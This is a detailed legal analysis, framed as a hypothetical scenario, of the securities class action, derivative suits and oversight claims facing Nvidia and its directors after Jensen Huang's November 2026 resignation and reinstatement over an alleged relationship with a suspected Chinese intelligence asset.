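# Legal and Insurance Exposure of Nvidia's Board after Jensen Huang's Reinstatement in November 2026

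## What happened at Nvidia in November 2026

Nvidia dominates the world market for chips that train and run artificial intelligence systems. In this hypothetical scenario, Jensen Huang, who co-founded the company in 1993, resigns as chief executive in November 2026 after press reports that US authorities believe a woman with whom he had a relationship is a Chinese intelligence asset. The board reinstates him less than two weeks later, citing assurances from the US government. By then, Nvidia faces a proposed investor suit, an FBI investigation and calls for congressional hearings. These concern what Huang, the company and its directors knew, what they told the market, and what the directors did about the risk that restricted chips were reaching China.

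### From the first report to the reinstatement

On 29 October the *New York Times* reported that US intelligence officials had identified a senior executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and large buyer of Nvidia's chips, as a source for Beijing, and that she had developed a "close relationship" with Huang. The newspaper also reported that officials had briefed President Trump on the finding and that he had taken no action, according to ABC News' *Nvidia responds to report that its CEO was allegedly targeted* (2026). *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang and China* (Mollman, 2026) describes the alleged aim as gathering information on American AI chips and perhaps getting Nvidia to push for greater Chinese access to them.

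Nvidia first responded through a spokesperson, who told ABC News that Huang's interactions with the executive were "not unusual or unexpected" and that meeting customers was part of a chief executive's job. The spokesperson also expressed confidence that the government would tell Nvidia if it thought anyone was a threat to American industry. The wording has some legal weight because a securities suit involves comparing what a company told the market with what it knew at the time.

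A second *Times* report, on 6 November, concerned a memo that had circulated in the Trump administration in the spring. According to *Nvidia investigates Chinese Spy Claims after CEO Jensen Huang admits affair* (Gooding, 2026), the memo described the executive as a spy for China's Ministry of State Security. On Sunday 8 November, Huang told Nvidia's staff in an email, "I was unfaithful to my wife." The company published the email as *A Message to Our Company*. He named nobody. On the security question, he wrote only that the board had opened an independent investigation and that he would cooperate fully.

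The board issued its own statement the same day. It said that a committee of independent directors would oversee the inquiry with outside counsel, and that the directors had "no reason to believe that either national security or NVIDIA secrets were compromised" and had confidence in Huang. On 10 November the independent directors announced that they had hired Joon Kim, a former acting US attorney in New York, and his law firm, Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz.

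The board publicly supported Huang for three days. It accepted his resignation on 11 November, according to the securities filing that Ehigiator (2026) cites in *Nigerian-American Professor John Dabiri Sits On Nvidia Board Amid Jensen Huang's Exit*. Nvidia announced the resignation on the 12th without giving a reason. Huang gave up the presidency, the chief executive's post and his board seat at once. Colette Kress, chief financial officer since 2013, became interim chief executive and kept her finance role. Harvey Jones, who joined the board in 1993, became the company's first chair. The directors said they would look for a permanent successor inside and outside Nvidia.

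On 17 November the board created a National Security and Export Control Oversight Committee, made up of directors Suzanne Nora Johnson (chair), Stephen Neal and John Dabiri. The committee must meet at least quarterly, and the company's existing national security and trade compliance teams now report to it directly. Anyone suing the directors for poor oversight will want to know which part of the board did this work before 17 November.

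Nvidia also reported its quarterly results that day. Jones opened the analyst call by saying that the board "does not intend" to bring Huang back (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*).

Six days later, on Monday 23 November, Nvidia announced that the directors had voted unanimously to restore Huang to all three positions with immediate effect. The release does not give the date of the vote. According to the release, the board acted on advice from the government and after a series of meetings with Huang that satisfied it of his "candor and ability to lead". Jones stayed on as chair, and the company began looking for a chief compliance officer, a new post. The independent directors' investigation, which the board had ordered, was still running when the board reinstated Huang, and the board promised that it would continue to its conclusion.

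News outlets differ by a day on how long Huang was gone. *Nvidia board joins Jensen Huang under scrutiny after reinstating embattled CEO* (Associated Press, 2026) gives 11 days, which is the gap between the two public announcements on 12 and 23 November. Counting from 11 November, when the board accepted his resignation, gives 12 days.

### Megaspeed and the export rules

The private relationship is legally relevant because of who the executive's employer is. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China to limit Chinese access to computing power with military uses. Nvidia responded by offering weaker chips that complied with the limits. The government has since loosened some of the rules. In December 2025, Trump allowed Nvidia to sell the H200, an older AI chip, to "approved customers" in China, while other restrictions stayed in place (Carbonaro, 2026,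 *Jensen Huang's defense of China under scrutiny after alleged spy affair*). ABC News reports that the US government takes 25% of the profits under the arrangement.

Such controls also cover re-export. A buyer in Singapore who sends restricted chips on to China without a licence breaks the American rules, even if the original sale to Singapore was lawful. The trade calls this diversion, and Megaspeed is suspected of it.

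Megaspeed is a cloud computing firm that fills data centres with chips and sells customers the use of them. It started in 2015 as 7Road International, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026). In October 2025 the *Times* reported that the US Commerce Department was examining whether Megaspeed had helped Chinese companies get round the export controls, according to Investing.com's summary, *Nvidia supplier Megaspeed under U.S. scrutiny for China ties* (2025). That was a full year before the first report of an intelligence operation, so Nvidia's directors can hardly argue that nobody had raised the subject. However, a newspaper report of an inquiry falls well short of proof of a violation.

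The *Times* put equipment purchases by a Megaspeed affiliate at $4.8 billion or more, a figure that EconoTimes' *Nvidia CEO Says Megaspeed Ties Were Routine After China Intelligence Report* (2026) repeats. There is no public estimate of how much of that equipment went to China, so the reporting does not support calling the affair a $4.8 billion diversion. EconoTimes also relays a Bloomberg report that Nvidia had reviewed where Megaspeed was using its chips. That review may help the company by showing that it checked on its customer, or hurt it, depending on what the reviewers found.

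Megaspeed says it takes the export laws seriously and cooperated with US inspections. It has hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its chips and verify its compliance, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). Without waiting for the result, the Commerce Department placed Megaspeed on the Entity List on 23 November, the day of Huang's return. The list is a register of foreign parties to whom nobody may ship controlled American goods without a licence. The department also listed Apex Enterprise Solutions, which AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer blacklisted by US* (2026) describes as a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese internet company Alibaba with business ties to Megaspeed. The listing cuts Megaspeed off from advanced chips, but it is an administrative measure, and no court has found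 that Megaspeed diverted anything.

### What Huang acknowledged and what others allege

Huang has publicly acknowledged infidelity and a failure to live up to his responsibility to colleagues, the board and shareholders, but he has not said that the infidelity involved the Megaspeed executive. The link to an alleged spy comes from the *Times*, which reported on 8 November that Huang had told the board of an intimate relationship with a business executive whom US intelligence considered an agent of China. Mollman treats the admission and the report separately, and a court would too, because the email is Huang's own statement, while the public knows of his conversation with the board only through a newspaper.

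The intelligence finding has the same weakness. US officials described it to reporters but have not published the evidence for it, and Reuters could not verify it independently, according to its explainer *Could Huang, Nvidia and Company's Board Be Held Liable Over Affair Scandal?* (Hals, 2026). China rejects the finding. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the reports baseless and slanderous on 30 October. *China dismisses claims of spy plot involving Nvidia CEO Huang* (PBS News, 2026) reports that the ministry repeated the denial at a briefing on 9 November. The executive did not respond to ABC News's request for comment.

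Even if the finding is right, it does not show what Huang knew. Trump said Huang told him he had no idea the woman was a spy. According to Mollman, no public evidence has established that Huang knew of her alleged role or knowingly acted for Chinese interests. Huang's long-standing argument that American companies should be free to sell in China is weak evidence either way, because Nvidia had an obvious commercial reason to want this. No authority has accused him of a crime.

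### The share price

Investors who sue over a fall in a share price must show when and why it fell, so the daily figures matter. Nvidia's shares had already dropped after Huang's email of 8 November, according to Hals. For the period after that, *NVIDIA is comeback kid as shares rocket* (Mawson, 2026) and *Jensen Huang is Back* (Singh, 2026) give enough prices and percentages to calculate the other figures, which are marked "about" below.

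| Date | Share price | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November, close | about $174 | last close before the resignation became public |
| 12 November, lowest point | about $149 | down 14.3% on the previous close |
| 12 November, close | $166.19 | down 4.3% on the previous close |
| 20 November, close | about $125.50 | down about 28% since 11 November |
| 23 November, 12:34 pm in New York | $166.60 | up 32.7% on 20 November |
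| 23 November, highest point | $171.50 | up about 37% on 20 November |

After the resignation was announced, Nvidia's shares fell about $7 by the end of the first day and roughly another $40 over the next six trading days. Most of the fall therefore came after Huang had left, in a week when the chair had publicly ruled out his return. This suggests that investors feared losing Huang more than they feared the allegations against him, although Nolan points out that the sell-off spread to other AI companies, so some of Nvidia's fall may reflect a wider slump.

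Nvidia's shares rose 31% on 23 November, adding roughly $1 trillion to the company's value, as Hong (2026) reports in *Wall Street just put a $1 trillion price on Jensen Huang*. At midday they were still about 4% below their level before the resignation. Shareholders who had held since 11 November had therefore lost little by then, while those who sold on 20 November had lost more than a quarter.

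### What Nvidia and Trump said about national security

Nvidia addressed the security question in one sentence of its 23 November release. It said the directors had heard from "senior levels of the United States government", and that what they heard made them "confident that Mr. Huang's reinstatement poses no national security risk". Nvidia did not name the officials or describe what they had told the directors.

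Trump was more open about his role. In a Truth Social post quoted by Nolan, he called the reinstatement the "correct and proper decision" and said the US government has "no reason to believe" that Huang's return poses "any risk" to national security. He also said that he had "convinced" the board. Trump owns Nvidia shares, according to ABC News, so he had a financial interest in the decision.

Both statements concern only the risk of having Huang back in charge. They do not withdraw the reported finding about the Megaspeed executive or address whether anything leaked during the relationship. The board has commented on a possible leak only once, on 8 November, when it said it had "no reason to believe" there had been one and had just opened an investigation to find out. How far a court would let directors rely on an assurance of this sort is a separate question, and members of Congress were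 disputing its worth within hours. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, said in a statement reported by the Associated Press that a vote in the boardroom "does not resolve a national security risk".

### Three kinds of legal exposure

In a securities class action, a few investors sue over their own losses and those of everyone else who bought the shares in a given period. They allege that false or misleading statements distorted the price. The defendants are usually the company and the executives who spoke for it, and any money recovered goes to the investors. Lawyers had proposed such a case against Nvidia by 12 November.

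In a derivative suit, a shareholder sues on Nvidia's behalf, usually against the directors, for harm to the company that they allegedly caused or failed to prevent. Any recovery goes to Nvidia, and the shareholder who sued gains only as a part-owner. Whether a suit is derivative also affects which part of the company's insurance might pay.

Government agencies can enforce the law without showing that any investor lost money. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, has opened a civil inquiry into whether Nvidia's disclosures misled investors, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Nolan cites. The FBI and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, are also investigating. Congress can demand documents and testimony, but it cannot fine Nvidia or convict anyone.

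## The investors' class action against Nvidia and Huang

Mark Kistenmacher, a retail investor, sued Nvidia and Huang in federal court in California on Monday 9 November 2026, the day after Huang's email to staff. He filed five minutes after the stock market closed, according to *Nvidia, CEO Huang Sued Over Disclosures Related to Suspected Chinese Spy* (Stempel, 2026), a Reuters story that a trade journal republished. The story's opening dates the suit to 9 October, which must be a mistake, because Kistenmacher relies on news reports from November and Law360's *Nvidia Investor Sues Over CEO's Fling With Suspected Spy* also reports that he filed on a Monday. The wrong date may come from the complaint, which originally covered share purchases from 9 October 2025.

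Reports also differ on which courthouse is handling the case. The case number, 5:26-cv-13448, has the San Jose division's prefix, but the judge, Charles Breyer, sits in San Francisco.

*Kistenmacher v. NVIDIA Corporation* has two defendants, the company and Huang. The directors face a separate derivative suit. Kistenmacher sues under section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 and Rule 10b-5, which ban deception in connection with buying or selling securities. He also sues under section 20(a), which makes anyone who controls a violator liable too, unless they acted in good faith and did not induce the violation. Huang could therefore owe damages for company statements he did not make.

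Kistenmacher amended the complaint on 13 November, according to *Nvidia Securities Class Action (NVDA)* (Levine, 2026). *Investor sues Nvidia over Huang's ties to suspected spy after 4.27% drop* (Rijo, 2026) gives 8 November 2026 as the end of the original class period, the span in which an investor must have bought shares to be included. The period now runs from 19 December 2024 to 12 November 2026, so it starts almost ten months earlier and includes the day Nvidia announced Huang's resignation.

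Investors who want to lead the case have until 8 January 2027 to ask the court. The law firm Faruqi & Faruqi's *NVDA SHAREHOLDER ACTION REMINDER* (2026) still gave that deadline on 5 December. Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, judges must presume that the applicant with the largest financial interest should lead, so a pension fund or asset manager may well replace Kistenmacher. The lead plaintiff would then normally file a fuller complaint, and Nvidia and Huang would move to dismiss it. The law firm Hagens Berman's *NVIDIA Corporation (NVDA) Securities Class Action* (2026) lists only one complaint, so there appear to be no other cases to consolidate with it yet.

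### The statements about Megaspeed

An investor must identify a statement that was false or that misled by leaving something out. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the part of Rule 10b-5 that governs statements covers an omission only if it makes something the company did say misleading.

The most specific statement in the case dates from 9 October 2025, when Nvidia allegedly said there was "no evidence of diversion" of its chips through Megaspeed. It also said its compliance team had reviewed Megaspeed's activities and found no illegal conduct, according to Australasian Lawyer's *Nvidia, CEO face shareholder class action over alleged investor deception* (2026). Whether "no evidence" was false depends on what Nvidia had found by that day, not on whether chips are later proved to have reached China.

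Nvidia's conduct earlier that year gives Kistenmacher his best argument. Federal investigators asked the company for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list the following month, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Faces Shareholder Suit as Congress Schedules Huang Interview* (2026). Four months later, the company was telling the public that it had no evidence of diversion. Investors can argue that this was a half-truth, since a reader would hardly guess that Nvidia had already stopped selling to the customer it was defending. Nvidia can reply that it had no evidence and stopped sales as a precaution while the government investigated. The strength of each argument will depend largely on why Nvidia imposed the block.

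Investors who bought shares in the first ten months of the class period, before 9 October 2025, could not have relied on the "no evidence" remark, so their claims need an earlier false statement.

Kistenmacher also challenges a description of Huang's dealings with Megaspeed as "normal". EconoTimes' *Nvidia Faces Investor Lawsuit Over Jensen Huang Disclosure Claims* (2026) attributes the word to Huang, while Levine's account of the complaint attributes it to the company. The difference matters because only the person or company with ultimate authority over a statement counts as its maker under Rule 10b-5. Kistenmacher argues that anyone who called the dealings normal had to add that Huang had a personal relationship with a Megaspeed executive. The defendants will probably say that "normal" is too vague to be false and that a relationship does not by itself change the terms of a sale. Proof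 that Megaspeed received favourable prices, scarce chips or a lighter compliance check because of Huang would badly damage that defence, but none is public.

### The ethics code and the Hewlett-Packard case

The amended complaint adds an allegation, based on news reports, that Huang had relationships with Nvidia employees who reported to him. Kistenmacher says the relationships broke the company's code of conduct and created risks that Nvidia should have disclosed.

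A precedent with similar facts works against this part of the case. Mark Hurd resigned as chief executive of Hewlett-Packard in 2010 after an internal inquiry into his expense reports and an undisclosed personal relationship with a contractor. The inquiry found that he had broken the company's conduct standards. Shareholders sued, arguing that Hewlett-Packard had deceived them by promoting its ethical standards while Hurd ignored those standards. In *Retail Wholesale & Department Store Union Local 338 Retirement Fund v. Hewlett-Packard* (2017), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, upheld the dismissal of the suit.

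The court reasoned that a code of ethics describes how a company wants its people to behave and does not claim as fact that they all do, so one person's breach does not make the code false. The judges also noted that securities rules push public companies to publish such codes, and that a contrary ruling would turn almost any breach into securities fraud. Hewlett-Packard had no separate duty to reveal Hurd's conduct, because its general statements about ethics did not imply that he was complying.

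The ruling binds Judge Breyer. To get around it, the investors would need to point to a concrete factual assurance, such as a statement that no executive had an undisclosed conflict of interest. The ruling gives Nvidia much less protection over Megaspeed, because "no evidence of diversion" is a claim about the results of an inquiry.

### Whether the information was material

A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important in deciding whether to trade. Megaspeed was Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to Hagens Berman, and an export violation could bring penalties well beyond the lost sales. A statement about diversion is therefore likely to be material.

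The relationship is harder to classify. An executive's infidelity would not normally affect the value of a chip company, but a relationship with someone at a customer under federal investigation could. The fall in the share price supports the investors on this point. Stempel puts the loss in market value on 9 November alone at about $190 billion.

Nvidia can argue that investors already knew about the Megaspeed inquiry and the intelligence finding, because the *New York Times* had reported the first in 2025 and the second on 29 October 2026. The disclosures that Levine lists from the complaint begin on 6 November. If the shares barely moved after the 29 October report, the defendants will ask why investors reacted so strongly to much the same information ten days later. The obvious reply is that Huang had by then admitted infidelity.

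### What Huang knew, and whether Nvidia knew it too

Scienter means intent to deceive, or recklessness severe enough to be treated as intent. In *Tellabs v. Makor* (2007), the Supreme Court held that the facts in the complaint must make scienter at least as plausible as any innocent explanation. The 1995 Act makes this harder by pausing the exchange of evidence until the judge has ruled on a motion to dismiss, so investors cannot demand Nvidia's internal emails to help them meet the test.

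If Huang had the relationship that the *Times* described, he knew about it. He has reportedly denied knowing that the woman was a suspected spy. Kistenmacher can show that "normal" was misleading by proving only the relationship, but he would have to prove more to show that Huang knowingly hid a national security risk.

Evidence about the sales block is more useful to him. Inquisitr's *Nvidia general counsel says he told Jensen Huang 'right away'* (2026) covers a transcript that two House committee chairmen released on 7 December. Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, said under oath that he had told Huang "right away" about the 2025 block on sales to Megaspeed. "I told him that we should do it, and he accepted it," Teter said. The day before Teter's interview, Huang had told the committees' leaders that he "didn't know until later, quite a bit later, in fact".

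Both men may be speaking honestly from memory. If Teter is right, Huang knew of the block before Nvidia's October 2025 statement. Even if Huang is right, Teter's account hurts the company because it means that Nvidia's top lawyer knew of the block when it happened. The company then cannot blame its ignorance on Huang, though it can still say that it had no evidence of diversion.

On 13 November Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the matter and internal correspondence, that Huang had misled several company leaders, including Teter and the chief marketing officer, about the nature of his relationship with the Megaspeed executive (AsiaOne, *Ex-Nvidia CEO misled top lawyer on affair with Chinese businesswoman, sources say*, 2026). The messages date from October, and Reuters agreed not to quote them word for word, according to a fuller copy of the story in Ya Libnan's *Nvidia scandal*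 (2026).

Evidence that Huang misled colleagues could help investors show that he understood the relationship to be a problem and chose to hide it, although misleading colleagues is not itself securities fraud. According to legal experts cited in Claims Journal's *Nvidia's Insurance Protects Board But Not Company Coffers From Litigation* (2026), the investors' case could be stronger if Huang had lied to investors as well. The messages appear to come from the weeks around the first *Times* report in October 2026, a year after the "no evidence" statement, so they reveal little about Huang's state of mind in 2025. They bear more directly on what Nvidia told the press in late October 2026, but only people who bought shares in the following two weeks or so could have relied on that.

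The Reuters report also raises a problem for the claim against the company. If Huang deceived the people who prepared Nvidia's statements, they may have believed what they wrote. But courts normally treat a chief executive's knowledge as the company's own. They make an exception when an executive acts purely for personal benefit and against the company, and Nvidia might argue that this applies because Huang hid the relationship for private reasons.

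The Ninth Circuit narrowed that exception in *In re ChinaCast Education Corporation Securities Litigation* (2015). ChinaCast's founder and chief executive had looted the company while assuring investors that it was healthy. The court still attributed his knowledge to ChinaCast, because outsiders had relied on the authority the company gave him to speak for it. Huang's case is much less extreme, and anything he said publicly as chief executive would probably bind Nvidia. It is less certain that a remark by a spokesperson he had misled would do so, because in *Glazer Capital Management v. Magistri* (2008) the same court generally required investors to show that the individual who made the statement had scienter.

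### How investors survived dismissal in the cryptocurrency case

Nvidia and Huang have fought a similar suit before, and it took investors almost five years to get past the pleading stage. Lawyers call it *Ohman*, after the Swedish fund manager E. Öhman J:or Fonder, which led the case with a Dutch pension fund. The investors bought shares between August 2017 and November 2018, when people were using Nvidia's gaming chips to mine cryptocurrency. They alleged that Nvidia and Huang hid how much gaming revenue came from miners, whose demand then collapsed.

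*In re NVIDIA Corporation Securities Litigation*, a page by the investors' lawyers at BLB&G, describes the case's history. Judge Haywood Gilliam dismissed the complaint in March 2020 but allowed the investors to amend it, then dismissed the amended complaint in March 2021. The Ninth Circuit revived the case in August 2023. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Nvidia's appeal, but in December 2024, after oral argument, it dismissed the appeal without deciding the legal question, which left the Ninth Circuit's ruling in place.

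ProgramBusiness' *Supreme Court's Decision in Nvidia Securities Case May Impact D&O Insurance Market* (2024) describes two types of evidence behind the revived complaint. Unnamed former employees described what they had seen inside Nvidia, including the sales data available to Huang, and an outside consulting firm estimated how much of the company's revenue had come from miners. The appeals court accepted the combination as enough to suggest that Huang knew his statements were wrong.

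Kistenmacher has nothing comparable yet. According to Levine, his allegations come largely from press reports. Newspapers' anonymous sources are a weak substitute for witnesses whose jobs and access a complaint can describe. A lead plaintiff with more money could look for former employees in compliance or sales. The new case has one advantage over *Ohman*, which is that Congress has already questioned Huang and Teter and published sworn testimony about what Huang knew. Investors can quote that testimony in an amended complaint despite the freeze on discovery.

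*Ohman* is close to its end. Judge Gilliam allowed the investors to proceed as a class in March 2026, and both sides accepted a mediator's proposal to settle for $290 million in September. They signed the agreement on 24 November, the day after Nvidia announced Huang's return. *Nvidia Agrees to Pay $290 Million to Settle 2018 Lawsuit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia denies wrongdoing and that a hearing on preliminary approval is due on 4 February 2027.

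### Reliance on the market price

Most investors never read a company's comments to journalists, so few could prove that they personally relied on one. Since *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), courts have let them rely on the share price instead. Courts reason that the price of a heavily traded share reflects public information, including false information, so anyone who buys at that price relies on that information indirectly. Nvidia's shares fit this theory as well as any, because they are among the most heavily traded in the world.

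Defendants can rebut the presumption by showing that a statement had no effect on the price. Nvidia tried this in *Ohman* and failed (Bloomberg Law, *NVIDIA Investors Gain Class Status in Crypto Mining Suit*, 2026). It then asked the Ninth Circuit for permission to appeal. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported the request, arguing that Judge Gilliam had misapplied the Supreme Court's *Goldman Sachs* decision on price impact (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *In re NVIDIA Corporation Securities Litigation*, 2026). The Ninth Circuit refused on 26 May.

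The 2021 *Goldman Sachs* decision could be more useful to Nvidia this time. Investors often argue that a false statement kept a share price from falling, and they measure the effect by the later drop, when the truth came out. The Supreme Court said that this inference is weaker when the original statement was generic and the later news was specific. "Normal" is generic, while a report that a chief executive was close to an alleged intelligence asset is very specific. The gap between "no evidence of diversion" and news of a diversion investigation is much smaller.

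### Why the shares fell

Investors must also prove loss causation, meaning that the concealed facts, and not something else, brought the price down. Levine gives the three falls in the complaint:

| Date | Fall in share price | Closing price |
|---|---|---|
| 9 November | $7.97 (4.27%) | $178.67 |
| 10 November | $9.78 (5.47%) | $168.89 |
| 12 November | $7.54 (4.34%) | $166.19 |

Together they total $25.29 a share. The stock partly recovered on 11 November, so the net fall from the 6 November close was $20.45, or about 11%. The deeper slump the following week is outside the class period.

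The fall on 9 November is the easiest to connect to the alleged fraud, because that was the first trading day after Huang's email and the board's announcement of an inquiry. But the Ninth Circuit held in *Loos v. Immersion* (2014) that news of an investigation does not on its own reveal a fraud, because the investigation may find nothing. The court softened this rule in *Lloyd v. CVB Financial* (2016), where a later disclosure confirmed what investors had feared when they learned of the investigation. The obvious candidate for a confirming event here is Megaspeed's addition to the Entity List on 23 November, but Nvidia's shares soared that day because Huang was back.

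It is less clear what new information moved the shares on 10 November, when Nvidia's main announcement was that the independent directors had hired lawyers. The investors' experts would have to separate any reaction to the scandal from wider market movements.

On 12 November the market learned that Huang had left. Nvidia will say that investors were pricing in the loss of a valued executive, and the rally on his return supports this. The investors will answer that he resigned because of the conduct he had concealed, so the concealment caused the fall in the share price. *Mineworkers' Pension Scheme v. First Solar* (2018) helps them, because the Ninth Circuit held that the market need not learn of the fraud itself if the concealed facts caused the loss directly enough. But the securities filing gives no reason for the resignation, and the link to Megaspeed's chip purchases is even weaker.

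### Damages and the 90-day cap

Claims Journal reports that Nvidia lost around $1 trillion in market value, or 20%, during the class period. The investors could not recover that whole amount. If the fall ended at the closing price on 12 November, it started from about $208 a share. The stock closed at $186.64 on 6 November, so roughly half of the loss would have come before the first drop in the complaint.

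Market value also includes shares that investors bought before 19 December 2024 and have held ever since. Those investors cannot claim for these shares, because Rule 10b-5 protects only people who bought or sold on false information. Investors who bought during the class period and sold before the truth emerged cannot claim either, because the price was still inflated when they sold. For other investors, damages are usually the amount by which the deception inflated the price on the day they bought, less any inflation left when they sold.

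The 1995 Act then caps damages at the price an investor paid minus the average closing price over the 90 calendar days that start when the correcting information reaches the market. For investors who sell within the 90 days, the average runs only to the date of sale. Congress reasoned that share prices often fall too far on bad news and then recover, and that defendants should not pay for the excess drop.

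If the period started on 12 November 2026, it will end on 9 February 2027 and contain 60 trading days. The parties may argue for an earlier start because the alleged truth came out over several days.

In this hypothetical example, an investor bought one share at $190 and still holds it, and a court finds that fraud had inflated the price by $25. In each case, the shares close at $150 for the first ten trading days and then settle at a new level for the other 50.

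| Hypothetical price for the last 50 days | 90-day average | Cap ($190 minus average) | Damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| $132: Huang stays away and the shares remain low | $135 | $55 | $25 |
| $180: Huang returns and the shares recover most of the loss | $175 | $15 | $15 |
| $204: Huang returns and the shares pass their old level | $195 | none left | $0 |

In the first case, the cap has no effect. A partial price recovery cuts the damages by 40%, and a full price recovery eliminates them, even though the fraud and the inflation are the same in all three cases. An investor who sold on the tenth day at $150 would have a cap of $40 and could still recover the full $25 in damages. The rally on Huang's return therefore mainly reduces the claims of investors who kept their shares. Those who sold during the slump have a higher cap, but they may be unable to recover much of their actual loss because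 most of the fall came after the class period.

The cap also weakens the longer class period. Nvidia's shares traded at about $130 on 19 December 2024, and anyone who bought at that price will recover nothing if the 90-day average is above $130. The shares were already above $166 on the day Huang came back.

### The Enron record

The largest securities class action settlement is the $7.2 billion that Enron's investors obtained in 2006, according to Stanford Law School figures in Claims Journal. That is about 0.7% of Nvidia's trillion-dollar fall. Enron had gone bankrupt, so the money came from banks and other defendants that investors accused of helping the company deceive them.

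Enron is a poor guide to what Nvidia might pay. Enron's accounts were false, and its shares became almost worthless and never recovered, so a damages cap based on later prices would have helped the defendants little. Nvidia's business was intact throughout, and its shares regained most of their losses within two weeks. Claims Journal notes that settlements tend to be the smallest percentage of investors' losses when those losses are largest.

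Nvidia has more than $50 billion in cash, enough to pay even a record settlement, but it has no insurance for securities claims against the company itself. Joel Fleming, a lawyer who represents shareholders, told Reuters that Huang's personal exposure is "theoretically" enormous, given how much market value the company lost, but he expects investors to pursue Nvidia's money first.

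## The suits against the directors for failure of oversight

Kistenmacher did not sue Nvidia's directors, but other shareholders have filed at least three derivative suits against them, two in federal court in California and one in Delaware, where Nvidia is incorporated. They argue that the directors harmed Nvidia by failing to oversee its export compliance and its chief executive.

### The three complaints

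A shareholder filed the first suit in the Northern District of California on 11 November 2026, the day the board accepted Huang's resignation. *Nvidia, Geopolitics, Export Controls, and D&O Risk* (LaCroix, 2026) identifies the defendants as Huang and the individual directors. The complaint opens with export controls rather than the relationship. It alleges that the US government treats Nvidia's high-end chips "as national-security assets and forbids their export to China", which is slightly too broad because there is an exception for the H200.

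Law360's *Nvidia Investor Sues Board Over Ex-CEO's Alleged Spy Affair* covers a California suit accusing directors and executives of making $2 billion from insider trades while ignoring red flags about Huang's relationship. This is probably the 11 November suit, because accounts of the second complaint do not mention insider trades. Insiders may lawfully sell shares if they do not use confidential information, and many sell under plans that fix the timing in advance. Delaware law lets a company recover an insider's profits if the insider had important confidential information and traded because of it. The shareholder would therefore have to show that each seller knew about the relationship when arranging the sales.

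Steve Schnipper filed the second suit in the same district on 18 November, as case 3:26-cv-14131. He is suing Huang, Colette Kress and Nvidia's current and former directors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nvidia Shareholder Sues Jensen Huang and Other Officers and Directors* (2026). He alleges that Nvidia's public filings were misleading from about 9 October 2025 to 8 November 2026, and he borrows from the class action's pleadings.

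Schnipper attributes the "no evidence of diversion" statement to John Rizzo, an Nvidia spokesperson speaking to the *New York Times*. Rizzo also said that Nvidia had visited Megaspeed's data centres several times and that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders. Schnipper contrasts this with the reaction of a Commerce Department official who visited a Megaspeed data centre in 2024 and found it "suspicious". Schnipper also alleges that the US government has been investigating Megaspeed since late 2024, well before Nvidia stopped selling to it.

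Rob Jennis, the trustee of a trust that owns Nvidia shares, filed the third suit on 4 December in the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears business cases without juries. The Straits Times' *Nvidia board sued by investor for rehiring Jensen Huang after affairs* (2026) describes it as the first complaint to discuss the reinstatement in detail. Jennis alleges that the board "found that Jensen had lied to it for a year" and reinstated him before finishing its own investigation. He also accuses Huang of breaching his duties to Nvidia by hiding the relationship.

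Jennis's account makes the two California suits harder to win, because if Huang deceived the board for a year, the other directors have a better excuse for not acting sooner.

### False proxy statements and other federal claims

Schnipper's main federal claim is under section 14(a) of the Securities Exchange Act, which bans misleading proxy statements. These are the documents a company sends shareholders before they vote, usually to elect directors and approve executives' pay. Many courts require only carelessness for this claim, so Schnipper may not have to prove that anyone meant to deceive.

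The plaintiff must still connect the vote to a loss, which is difficult when shareholders voted only to re-elect the board. In *General Electric v. Cathcart* (1992), the federal appeals court in Philadelphia rejected the theory that a misleading proxy statement causes a company's losses by keeping bad directors in office. The shareholders had not voted for the mismanagement itself. That decision does not bind a California judge, but Nvidia will cite it. A vote on pay has a more direct financial effect, but Huang's pay, which Schnipper puts at $36 million for fiscal 2026, would be a small recovery for a company of Nvidia's size.

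Schnipper also wants the individual defendants to contribute to whatever Nvidia pays in the class action. This claim has value only if Nvidia pays investors something. His other claims include unjust enrichment, abuse of control, gross mismanagement and waste of corporate assets. They largely depend on the same facts as his claim that the directors breached their fiduciary duties of care and loyalty to the company. He is also asking for reforms to how Nvidia is run.

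### What Nvidia itself has lost

The plaintiffs in a derivative suit must show losses to the company, such as legal costs, fines or lost sales. The fall in Nvidia's share price is the shareholders' loss, so it is not the measure of damages. The shares were back down to around $130 on 7 December, according to *Nvidia investor sues board for damage caused by rehiring Huang*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post.

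Jennis proposes a much larger loss. He argues that Huang's secrecy inflated the share price and that Nvidia's damages might include the $290 billion share repurchase plan that the board authorised in 2025. But Nvidia received shares for whatever it spent under the plan, so it lost at most the amount by which it overpaid. If it had spent the entire $290 billion at prices 5% too high, it would have overpaid by about $14 billion. Jennis would also have to prove that investors would have paid less had they known about the relationship.

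### What the oversight duty requires

Delaware law governs the directors' duties even in the California suits, because courts apply the law of the state of incorporation to disputes over a company's internal management. Delaware law normally protects directors through the business judgment rule, the presumption that courts will not second-guess decisions that directors make in good faith, on an informed basis and without a conflict of interest. Because the rule protects only decisions, it does not cover a board that never considered a matter.

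Shareholders can sue directors for failing to oversee the company. Lawyers call this a Caremark claim, after a 1996 Chancery decision about a healthcare company whose employees had allegedly paid doctors illegally for referrals. The law firm Gibson Dunn's presentation *Board Oversight of Compliance Major Investigations and Interactions with Enforcers* (2025) describes two ways directors can breach their duty of oversight. They can completely fail to set up a system for reporting or control, or they can set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it. Shareholders usually bring the second type of claim by alleging that directors saw warning signs and deliberately did nothing.

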